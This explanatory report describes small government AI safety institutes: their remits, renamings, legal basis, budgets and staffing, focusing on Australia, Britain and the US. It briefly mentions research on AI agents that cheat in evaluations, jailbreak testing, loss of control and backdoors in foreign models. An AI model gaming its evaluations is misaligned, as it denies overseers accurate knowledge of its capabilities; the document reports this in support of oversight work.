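# Small Government AI Safety Institutes That Test Frontier Models: Remit, Staffing and Limits

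## What a government AI safety institute is

A government AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models, mostly to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm or escape human control. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and governments in Asia, Europe, Canada and Australia have since set up their own. A private company gives the institute access to a model, often before releasing it to the public. The institute's researchers test the model and report the results to the company and to their own government. In nearly every case, the institute has no power over what the company does next.

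Government AI safety institutes are less free-standing than the word "institute" suggests. The British one, now named the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The names are also a poor guide to what these bodies do, since some use "security", "standards" or "evaluation" in place of "safety".

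### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes concern themselves with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a letter. The frontier has no precise boundary. The British institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged that the term was contested and used it for the cutting edge of the technology. It also left room for narrow systems, built for a single task, if their potential for harm was high. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) still defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It also includes agents built on top of such models, which plan and carry out multi-step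 tasks with little human intervention. Because the frontier moves each time a company produces something better, testing never finishes, and results become outdated along with the models they describe.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the early British tests examined whether a model could make cyber-attacks easier, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that an attacker might use, or take a series of actions by itself in ways that people would struggle to control. They also examined whether an ordinary user could "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.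 Some of this work takes the form of red teaming, in which people act as adversaries and look for weaknesses.

Under the British institute's founding document, evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for release. The institute will not declare any system "safe" and bears no responsibility for release decisions. Officials also warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. Araujo and colleagues, however, find evaluations appealing because they are tests which, "when passed or not, should lead to predefined actions". The two descriptions are compatible only if somebody other than the tester takes the action, whether that is the company, a minister or a regulator.

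### Why governments wanted their own testers

In early 2023, the companies that made the most advanced AI models did most of the testing themselves, and a few nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research were only getting started. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The UK government said that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Even an honest developer has a conflict of interest, because it decides what to test, how thoroughly to test it and how much to publish, while standing to gain from an early release.

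That argument alone would justify any independent tester, including a nonprofit or a paid auditor. The case for a *government* tester rests on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon would help an attacker, the tester has to know what the attacker would still be missing, and states keep that kind of information classified. British officials concluded that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security. They also wanted to understand the technology themselves so that ministers could write sensible policy for it, and they gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. A more modest reason was that competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies can share with each other, and a public body could act as a go-between.

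Araujo and colleagues add that a government has leverage because a company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily may be compelled to later. That is plausible, but the leverage depends on how credible the threat of compulsion is. By April 2024 journalists were reporting that companies had withheld models from the British institute, though the institute denied this. In autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that access resumed after 17 days and that the institute had no legal power to demand it in the meantime. Government testers have therefore only partly solved the verification problem, because before release they can check claims only about the models that companies agree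 to show them.

### From Bletchley Park to a network

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It became permanent in November, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, in what the Australian Government calls the Seoul statement of intent. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The agreement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, as given in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network promises "technical alignment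 on AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

| Government | Body, under its present name | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | November 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 |
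| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | January 2025 |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 |

Some governments created new bodies, while others gave the role to existing ones. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, which dated from 2022. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from 2024, suggested that the new bodies moved faster. The British taskforce published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days of its leadership being announced. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The pattern is not firm, since Singapore's converted centre had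 already red-teamed a frontier model by then.

A country can belong to the network without having a working institute. Australia signed in Seoul and announced its institute eighteen months later. Kenya, the only African member, joined without giving details of an institute, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single one for the whole continent. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya but not Germany, Italy or India, although India has an institute. This is why totals differ between accounts. China is also outside the network. A group of Chinese organisations has used the name Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues saw little sign of government involvement in it in 2024.

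### The first institutes, as they looked in 2024

The usual starting point for describing these bodies is still a study by Araujo and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in October 2024. It compared seven jurisdictions and based its general description on three of them, Britain, the United States and Japan, which it called the "first wave". All three institutes were government bodies without regulatory powers. They relied on technical experts and concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. Their work covered research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were central to each.

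Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' lack of regulatory power as mostly an advantage. An agency that imposes penalties needs procedures to ensure fairness, and it attracts political fights. A small group of specialists without such powers could move quickly and stay on good terms with the companies whose models it needed. They also reported that some critics feared closeness to the industry would compromise the institutes' impartiality and weaken the appetite for real regulation. Others thought the institutes would duplicate existing standards organisations, or that testing a model in isolation would miss the harm it does where people actually use it. Araujo and colleagues accepted some of these objections and acknowledged that putting expertise and regulatory power in one agency might produce technically sounder rules.

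The pattern reflected what the institutes planned to do as much as what they had done. Of the three, only the British institute had published substantial work on specific evaluations. The American institute had a detailed programme but had published little, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

The work has spread since the study. In July 2026 the network completed its first shared guidance on how to evaluate models, and the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published work on an open problem in the field. The British institute, the American one and the network itself have all dropped "safety" from their names. The study also expected a second wave of institutes with more interest in innovation, and named France and India as likely candidates. Both countries founded theirs within four months.

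The idea that a body without powers can stay clear of politics has aged worst. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the American center had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people argue that this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, but the center is now far from the insulated group of experts described in the 2024 study.

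The description still holds for legal powers, though. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats that the first institutes cannot force a pause in deployment or impose sanctions.

### Testing, advising, setting standards and enforcing

"No regulatory power" doesn't specify what a body does, so it helps to distinguish between testing, advising, setting standards and enforcing. Suppose a model gives usable help to someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Testing means establishing that it does so, and under what conditions. Advising means telling a minister or the developer what might be done about it. Setting standards means specifying how every developer should check for the problem, or how strong the safeguards should be. Enforcing means ordering this developer to fix it, with a penalty if it refuses.

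In other industries, one agency may do several of these jobs. The Associated Press report compares the American center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. In AI, separate bodies usually do these jobs. The UK government said that its institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and in 2024 a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, handled official standards.

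The boundaries of an institute's role are least clear for standards. Araujo and colleagues distinguish *developing* a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from *setting* one, which turns that guideline into a rule that people must follow and that someone can often enforce. Several institutes develop standards. This work is close to testing, because a test that others can repeat is already partway to being a standard.

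The EU's AI Office is the exception. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluations, require changes and impose fines. CFG argued that it is not an AI safety institute, and that a body that polices companies may find it harder to win their trust. The point about trust has some merit, but a regulator also needs trust less because it can compel cooperation that a voluntary tester has to request.

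This report covers institutes with an evaluative mandate, meaning a remit to test models and report the results without the power to require anything of a developer. No institute only tests, though. Any institute that reports a finding to a minister is advising to some degree, and most contribute to guidelines.

Most of them are also small, which here means a budget of roughly US$15 million a year or less and at most a few dozen staff. This threshold is informal. The institutes of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea fall below it, as does the American center, which is surprising given how many of the leading developers are based in the United States. India's institute has a small initial budget, but its size is harder to measure because it works through partner institutions. France's is even harder to classify because its funding is unclear. Britain's is far above the threshold,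 and the AI Office is a different kind of body.

Setting up an institute seems to be easier than building the technical ability to test models. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using data up to the end of August 2026. They found most of the countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The assessment used public information, so a country that tests models in secret would look weaker than it is.

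## What the institutes' remits include and leave out

A remit is the set of tasks a government gives a public body. Few AI safety institutes have a founding law, so most have their remits set out in a policy paper, a press release or an official web page. Besides testing, governments have asked the institutes to advise regulators, fund research, work on standards and take part in diplomacy, though the institutes have so far done little on some of these tasks.

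### Australia's three goals

Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, support regulators and agencies as they respond to emerging risks and harms, and "shape safe AI development, deployment and international governance in Australia's interests". It also advises the agencies that enforce Australia's existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. It represents Australia in the international network, and it monitors how people use AI across the economy and how this affects families, communities and businesses.

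The remit does not include rule-making. Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech as Australia's assistant minister for technology, said that the institute "works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself". A sister body, the National AI Centre, provides practical guidance for businesses and the public. The prime minister's department has also had an Office of AI since July 2026. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, that office coordinates the design of a new national AI standard and the legislation for it, including mandatory requirements for large data centres. The institute can therefore try to "shape" AI development only by persuasion and evidence.

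The three goals are also at different stages. Charlton reported that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but did not name the models or give results. Two research projects were under way. One, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, concerns what happens when many AI agents interact. A malicious instruction or false output from one agent may spread through a network of agents, and no single organisation sees or controls the whole network. The other project, led by the national science agency CSIRO with the institute's support, concerns how people can oversee and check very capable systems.

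There is less to report on the Australian institute's help for regulators, much of which it describes in the future tense. It says it "will provide" technical information and "will gain" insights from monitoring real-world effects. Charlton gave no example of a regulator that had acted on its findings, which is unsurprising for such a young body. For now, the institute looks more like a testing and research group than its three goals suggest.

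### How the other remits compare

| Country | Parent body | Basis | Main functions | Risks named or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | National AI Plan | Testing, support for regulators, shaping development and governance | Frontier capabilities and real-world harms; no rule-making |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Research through two partners, international work | Synthetic content, fraud, loss of human oversight |
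| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | Research on testing, safer design and governance | Includes AI-generated content |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Joint decision of several ministries | Study of test methods, standards, national hub | Very broad; no research and development |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision, later a statute | Evaluation, research, international cooperation | Misuse, technical failures, loss of control |
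| France | Several existing state bodies | Government decision | Evaluation, security analysis, support for regulation | National security, reliability of models |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | IndiaAI Mission | Standards and research with partner institutions | Risks specific to Indian society and languages; no regulation |
| Kenya | None announced | Network membership only | None announced | None announced |
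| Britain | Cabinet Office | Government decision | Evaluation, research, information exchange | Cyber, chemical, biological, crime, loss of control; not bias or free speech |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Government decision | Evaluation, voluntary standards, tracking foreign AI | Cyber, biological, chemical, foreign systems |

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is closer to a research programme with a policy office attached. It aims to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the office handles policy coordination and international engagement, and the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Canada, manages projects that investigators propose. The National Research Council,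 a federal agency, carries out projects that the government chooses. These could cover cybersecurity or joint work with other institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

The Canadian institute's mandate included testing from the beginning but didn't define it. A senior official told The Logic at the launch that the government was still working out which risks to test for and whether to examine models before release. The government also presented the institute as a complement to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill lapsed in January 2025, two months after the launch.

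Japan's institute is a coordinating hub by design and does no research and development of its own. The ministries that created it placed it inside an existing technology agency. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed examining methods of evaluating AI safety first among the institute's tasks. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) described its role as carrying out surveys, examining evaluation methods, creating standards and bringing together knowledge from industry and universities. By the following summer, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) gave its purpose as supporting public and private efforts to promote safe use of AI.

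Japan has one of the widest definitions of risk. In its 2025 annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute counted physical, psychological and economic harms among the societal risks of AI, and noted effects on employment and culture. An institute that acts as a hub can cover a broad scope with fairly little work, because it can collect other people's findings about jobs or mental health without running the studies. An institute that does its own testing has to choose which risks to study.

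France and India show the same mixture. The French government formed its institute by joining up existing agencies, and assigned it to analyse security risks, support regulation and test how well models perform. India considered a regulatory role for its institute in 2024 but moved towards standards and identifying risks instead, with universities and companies doing much of the work.

### Why the same few dangers dominate

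Institutes that run their own tests mostly examine whether AI systems can help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether people could lose control of an AI system. Ministers and officials choose these subjects, usually without a vote in parliament. They do so partly because of the argument for having a government tester at all, which depends on classified knowledge.

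Another reason is that these dangers are suited to laboratory testing. Testers can ask a model to break into a simulated network or plan an experiment with a pathogen, and the result is informative about the model wherever people later use it. Whether an AI system discriminates against job applicants also depends on the employer's software, the applicants and what the hiring manager does with the output. The UK government recognised this in 2023 and expected to study societal impacts partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation has to ask companies for that data as well as the model.

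Existing regulators also cover many everyday harms. Charlton divided AI safety into two "horizons". The near one includes unsafe chatbots for children, faulty medical devices and unfair automated decisions, and Australia leaves it largely to the agencies that enforce consumer, health and workplace law. The far one includes autonomous systems, biological risks, mass persuasion and above all misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment is on the list more because no older agency is responsible for it than because governments have secret knowledge about it. They have no special records on AI systems that deceive their operators.

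These are good reasons, but they don't settle which risks an institute should study. Britain's AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*, so at least some social effects can be tested under controlled conditions. Governments also disagree about how much evidence a danger needs before it deserves attention. Charlton argued for preparing against risks that "we cannot yet fully evidence", because waiting for proof might mean waiting too long. The American center has instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks". Both principles put cyber-attacks and biological weapons near the top, but only the Australian one gives a clear reason to study loss of control.

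Canada's limits are different again. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the CIFAR programme would begin with known and emerging risks, ahead of the possibility that a far more intelligent AI threatens human survival, and would not fund research on environmental impacts. The official Canadian remit lists impersonation and fraud through synthetic content before systems that might hinder human oversight.

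Institutes probably agree partly because they imitate one another. Australia signed cooperation agreements with Britain and Canada in May 2026, and Charlton called the British institute the global leader on frontier risks and expected its experience to "flow directly" into Australia's. Politics is another reason, since hardly anyone objects to a government studying whether AI could help to make a nerve agent, whereas in some countries a finding that a model is politically or racially biased starts a dispute over who decided what counts as bias. The British and American renamings both show ministers avoiding that dispute.

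### What Britain dropped in February 2025

The UK government gave its institute a wide original remit in 2023. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do foundational safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The government named four areas for early evaluations: dangerous capabilities, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.

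On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists and the national cyber security agency.

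How much this changed is disputed. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) called it a significant change in how Britain approached AI safety. Meyer is right about the stated priorities, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in 2023, before the government disowned bias as a focus. But the change to the institute's research looks smaller. The institute gave up the most politically disputed part of its social research and kept a good deal of the rest. Charlton lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among the priorities of the British institute's May 2025 research agenda, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems.

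Freedom of speech is the odd exclusion, since it was not among the government's 2023 evaluation priorities. The most likely explanation is that the phrase was meant for an American audience, because JD Vance, the US vice-president, criticised European limits on speech at the same conference on the same day.

### Two American renamings

The American institute's remit changed more. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it had focused on understanding and defining AI's risks and on guidance for reducing them. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's main point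 of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research.

The center kept several of its old tasks: developing guidelines and voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Lutnick added the assessment of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden "backdoors" and covert foreign influence, and regular study of how the United States compares with its rivals. The center must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a diplomatic task that no other institute has in this form. This makes it an awkward member of a network whose other members help their own regulators.

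The examples of demonstrable risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among them, but the words "such as" before the list show that it is not exhaustive, and staff have worked beyond it. The center's research blog includes work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to the misalignment that worries Charlton.

Nine months later, a presentation by NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, listed five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. None of these explicitly covers finding out whether models are dangerous, but the center continued to test them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new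 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. The center had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives, so a ministerial statement had changed its terms with developers.

In October 2026, as part of a wider change in vocabulary, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate. The center's remit barely changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small changes to the names of NIST's internal units.

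The center's recent work covers both halves of its remit. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as its instructions on foreign systems require. NIST is also collecting public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. This guidance is traditional safety-institute work under a new name. But the center now publishes fewer test results, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why.

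### Which department Britain's institute belongs to

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British institute's parent department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* states that responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same move. The institute's own website and many other accounts are out of date and still describe it as part of the old department.

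Other accounts place the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two offices are easy to confuse because the new one absorbs core functions of the Cabinet Office and houses a new AI Taskforce. The official fact sheet puts the taskforce in the new office but the institute in the Cabinet Office, so the Cabinet Office is more likely to be correct. The Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which supports this placement. Leung also became security adviser to the taskforce.

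The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister. At the end of November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to him directly and publicly in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The footer of the web page still placed them in the old science department.

### Existing by ministerial decision

A statute that creates a public body normally sets the body's purpose and how its head is appointed. It may also protect the head from dismissal or require the body to publish its findings. An institute created by ministerial decision has none of these provisions unless the minister grants them. The minister can rename it, change its priorities, move it or close it without asking parliament.

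Britain has done the first three of these. Parliament had no part in the decision to rename the institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee about the new name on 24 February, ten days after announcing it in Munich, and UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a written statement of the same date.

Most institutes are not separate legal bodies. For example, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists a memorandum between Australia and Canada on AI safety cooperation, and the parties to it are the two countries' industry departments. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, but it allows the science minister to run one without requiring it.

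The institutes belong to the state and sell nothing, which gives them some independence from the companies they test. But they have very little independence from their own ministers, several of whom have the job of promoting the AI industry. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister when its institute launched, told The Logic that the institute would build trust, which would encourage adoption and so raise productivity. Charlton likewise called safety "the enabler" of the AI opportunity. This argument is reasonable, and it gives an industry ministry a reason to fund testing, but less reason to support the institute when it finds something that ought to slow adoption.

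The American center is under close political control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the ABC News report, critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because few results have been published.

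A statute would not have solved all of these problems. NIST has a firm basis in law, and that did not protect the center inside it. Both institutes have also survived so far without a statute of their own. Britain's has outlasted one change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, and has moved nearer to the centre of power. In the United States, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute set up alongside it and changed its job. Both bodies survived because their governments found a use for them. An institute in that position has a strong reason to stay useful to whoever is in office, and it can lose its freedom to choose what it studies and publishes long before anyone considers closing it.

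## Budgets and staff

Britain spends nearly US$90 million a year on its AI safety institute. The small institutes with known budgets get about US$5 million to US$11 million, and Australia's budget pays for perhaps twenty people. An institute of that size cannot test every new model for every danger, and it has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests.

### What each government spends

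Governments announce these budgets in different currencies and over different periods. The table gives yearly averages in US dollars, converted at round rates of 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar and US$1.35 to the pound.

| Government | Budget | Yearly average | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | $5.2 million |
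| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | $7.3 million |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | About A$11 million | $7.7 million |
| United States | US$11.0 million a year, before a planned increase | US$11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Britain | £66 million a year | £66 million | $89 million |

The Australian figures are the firmest. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), the institute's parent, published amounts for four years in its February budget update. They total A$29.85 million, which press reports usually round to A$29.9 million. A table the department gave to the Senate adds A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, so the funding has no end date. All of the money is for the department's own running costs. The institute has no separate fund for grants, whereas Canada's institute pays for outside research through CIFAR.

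The figures for Singapore and Britain are second-hand. Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, put Singapore's budget at around A$11 million a year in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. The British figure of £66 million a year (A$127 million at the rates used here) comes from *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, which had campaigned for an Australian institute. The figure is probably about right, since Weatherall reported that Britain's 2025 spending review gave its institute around A$460 million. The review covers three years of day-to-day spending and four years of capital, so that is between A$115 million and A$153 million a year.

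Published figures for the American center's budget differ, perhaps because they count different things. Congress allocated it US$10 million for 2026, NIST (2026) gave its budget as US$11.0 million, and IFP, an American think tank, put its operating budget at US$15 million. IFP argues that the center needs more money to do the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

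NIST planned to raise the center's budget to US$28.0 million in the 2027 financial year, well above the level of a small institute. The stated aims of the increase were faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, so it is unclear how much would go to testing for dangers. The same budget request cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from US$844 million to US$729 million, which could offset part of the center's increase if it relies on scientists elsewhere in NIST.

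Japan and South Korea run their institutes inside much larger technology agencies, and India's works through partner institutions, so a budget for the institute alone would show only part of what it can draw on. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has its own specialists but also works with two separately budgeted agencies, CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate (electronic intelligence and cybersecurity).

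### How many people Australia's money pays for

If the Australian institute spends 70% of its budget on staff, and each person costs A$250,000 a year in salary, pension contributions, office space, equipment and administrative support, its average budget of about A$7.5 million would pay for 21 people.

Both assumptions are rough. The department advertised salaries of A$122,000 to A$173,000 for research scientists and engineers, and A$180,000 to A$200,000 for the head of research and testing, so A$250,000 may be a little high for the average employee. The same money would pay for 26 people at A$200,000 each, or 17 at A$300,000. If the institute spends 60% or 80% of its budget on staff instead of 70%, it can employ 18 or 24 people, so reaching 50 would take very different assumptions.

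The average also hides large changes from year to year. Australia's financial year begins in July.

| Financial year | Budget | People it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3.6 million | 10 |
| 2026–27 | A$10.5 million | 29 |
| 2027–28 | A$7.8 million | 22 |
| 2028–29 | A$8.0 million | 22 |
| Each year from 2029–30 | A$7.9 million | 22 |

The first year's budget could support more staff than it appears to. The government announced the institute in late November 2025 and most job applications closed in mid-January, so hardly any new recruit could have drawn more than about five months' pay before the financial year ended in June. Money for ten people over a full year is enough for twenty over six months. The second-year peak probably doesn't mean 29 permanent staff, because the department would have to let seven of them go a year later. More likely, some of the extra A$2.8 million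 or so is for one-off costs such as computer systems.

This is an estimate of how many staff the budget can support, and the actual number may differ. The best guide to how the department meant to use them is its planning papers, which it released under freedom-of-information law with many passages blacked out. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a branch with four teams but gives no total for its staff. One team monitors emerging risks and existing harms. Another does the technical evaluations. A third advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The fourth handles requests from the rest of the public sector and tracks how regulators respond to the risks reported to them.

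If the 21 staff were divided evenly, each team would have about five people. The department planned to give priority to technical experts, so the evaluation team may well be larger, but even half the staff would be only ten or eleven people. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. If ten people had to cover cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, each subject would have two or three, and one resignation could leave the institute unable to judge results in that subject. This is a strong reason for small institutes to pool their work.

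An institute with twenty staff also has to brief ministers, answer senators, attend international meetings and manage purchases, just as one with two hundred does. Even the British institute struggles to satisfy everyone. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had only just received a reply, which offered a date when members would be away.

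### Why a test costs more to build than to run

On the same assumptions, the Australian institute has about A$2.2 million a year for everything other than staff. This has to cover computing, secure facilities, outside specialists and test environments for models.

Computing costs depend on the model. For a commercial model, a tester usually pays the developer according to use, as other customers do. A large open-weight model needs specialised chips, which the institute has to rent, buy or borrow. Secure facilities are harder to price. A test that draws on classified knowledge of weapons needs rooms, networks and staff approved for secret material, so an institute cannot simply run it on an ordinary cloud service. The Australian department had to buy its computer systems under the government's digital procurement rules and its protective security framework. Officials warned that buying systems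 and hiring staff would take several months, and listed the purchase of systems among the things that could delay the institute.

Outside specialists make sense for skills that an institute needs only occasionally. A virologist might spend three weeks checking whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but few institutes of twenty people have enough work to employ one all year. The Australian institute's parent department, however, is under pressure to use fewer contractors. Over four years, the budget update that gave the institute A$29.8 million also cut the department's spending on consultants, contractors, labour hire and other non-wage costs by A$54.6 million. The cut applies to the whole department and need not fall on the institute, but it is unlikely to make it easier to bring in outside specialists.

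Most of the cost of a good test is in preparing it. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, specialists have to design a realistic network and build it from working machines. They check that a skilled attacker could get in and that no accidental shortcut would make success meaningless. They also write rules for scoring partial progress and, ideally, ask human experts to attempt the task, because a model's score means little without a comparison. Running the test then takes only computing time and someone to check the logs.

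Building a test can cost far more than running it. In an invented but realistic example, three specialists who each cost A$250,000 a year spend six months building a simulated network, for a total of A$375,000, or about US$260,000. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra against the British institute's hardest simulated network cost US$168, so building the test would cost more than 1,500 times as much. The expense also recurs, because a test that every new model passes can't show which model is more dangerous, and somebody has to build a harder test.

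A small institute may be able to test a new model at very little cost if another institute has already built the test and will share it. But according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute cautioned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and that cheaper ones can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails with a small computing allowance may succeed with a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could pay for. So an institute that saves money on running tests may produce a falsely reassuring result, which is arguably worse than no result.

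### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

In job advertisements for Australia's institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked for about five years of rigorous empirical research from senior research scientists and about three from more junior ones. Candidates needed hands-on experience with frontier models, such as evaluating them, attacking them or studying how they influence people. Acceptable backgrounds included psychometrics, behavioural science and cybersecurity as well as machine learning. The department also sought engineers to build and run the testing software, and risk specialists to turn technical findings into advice.

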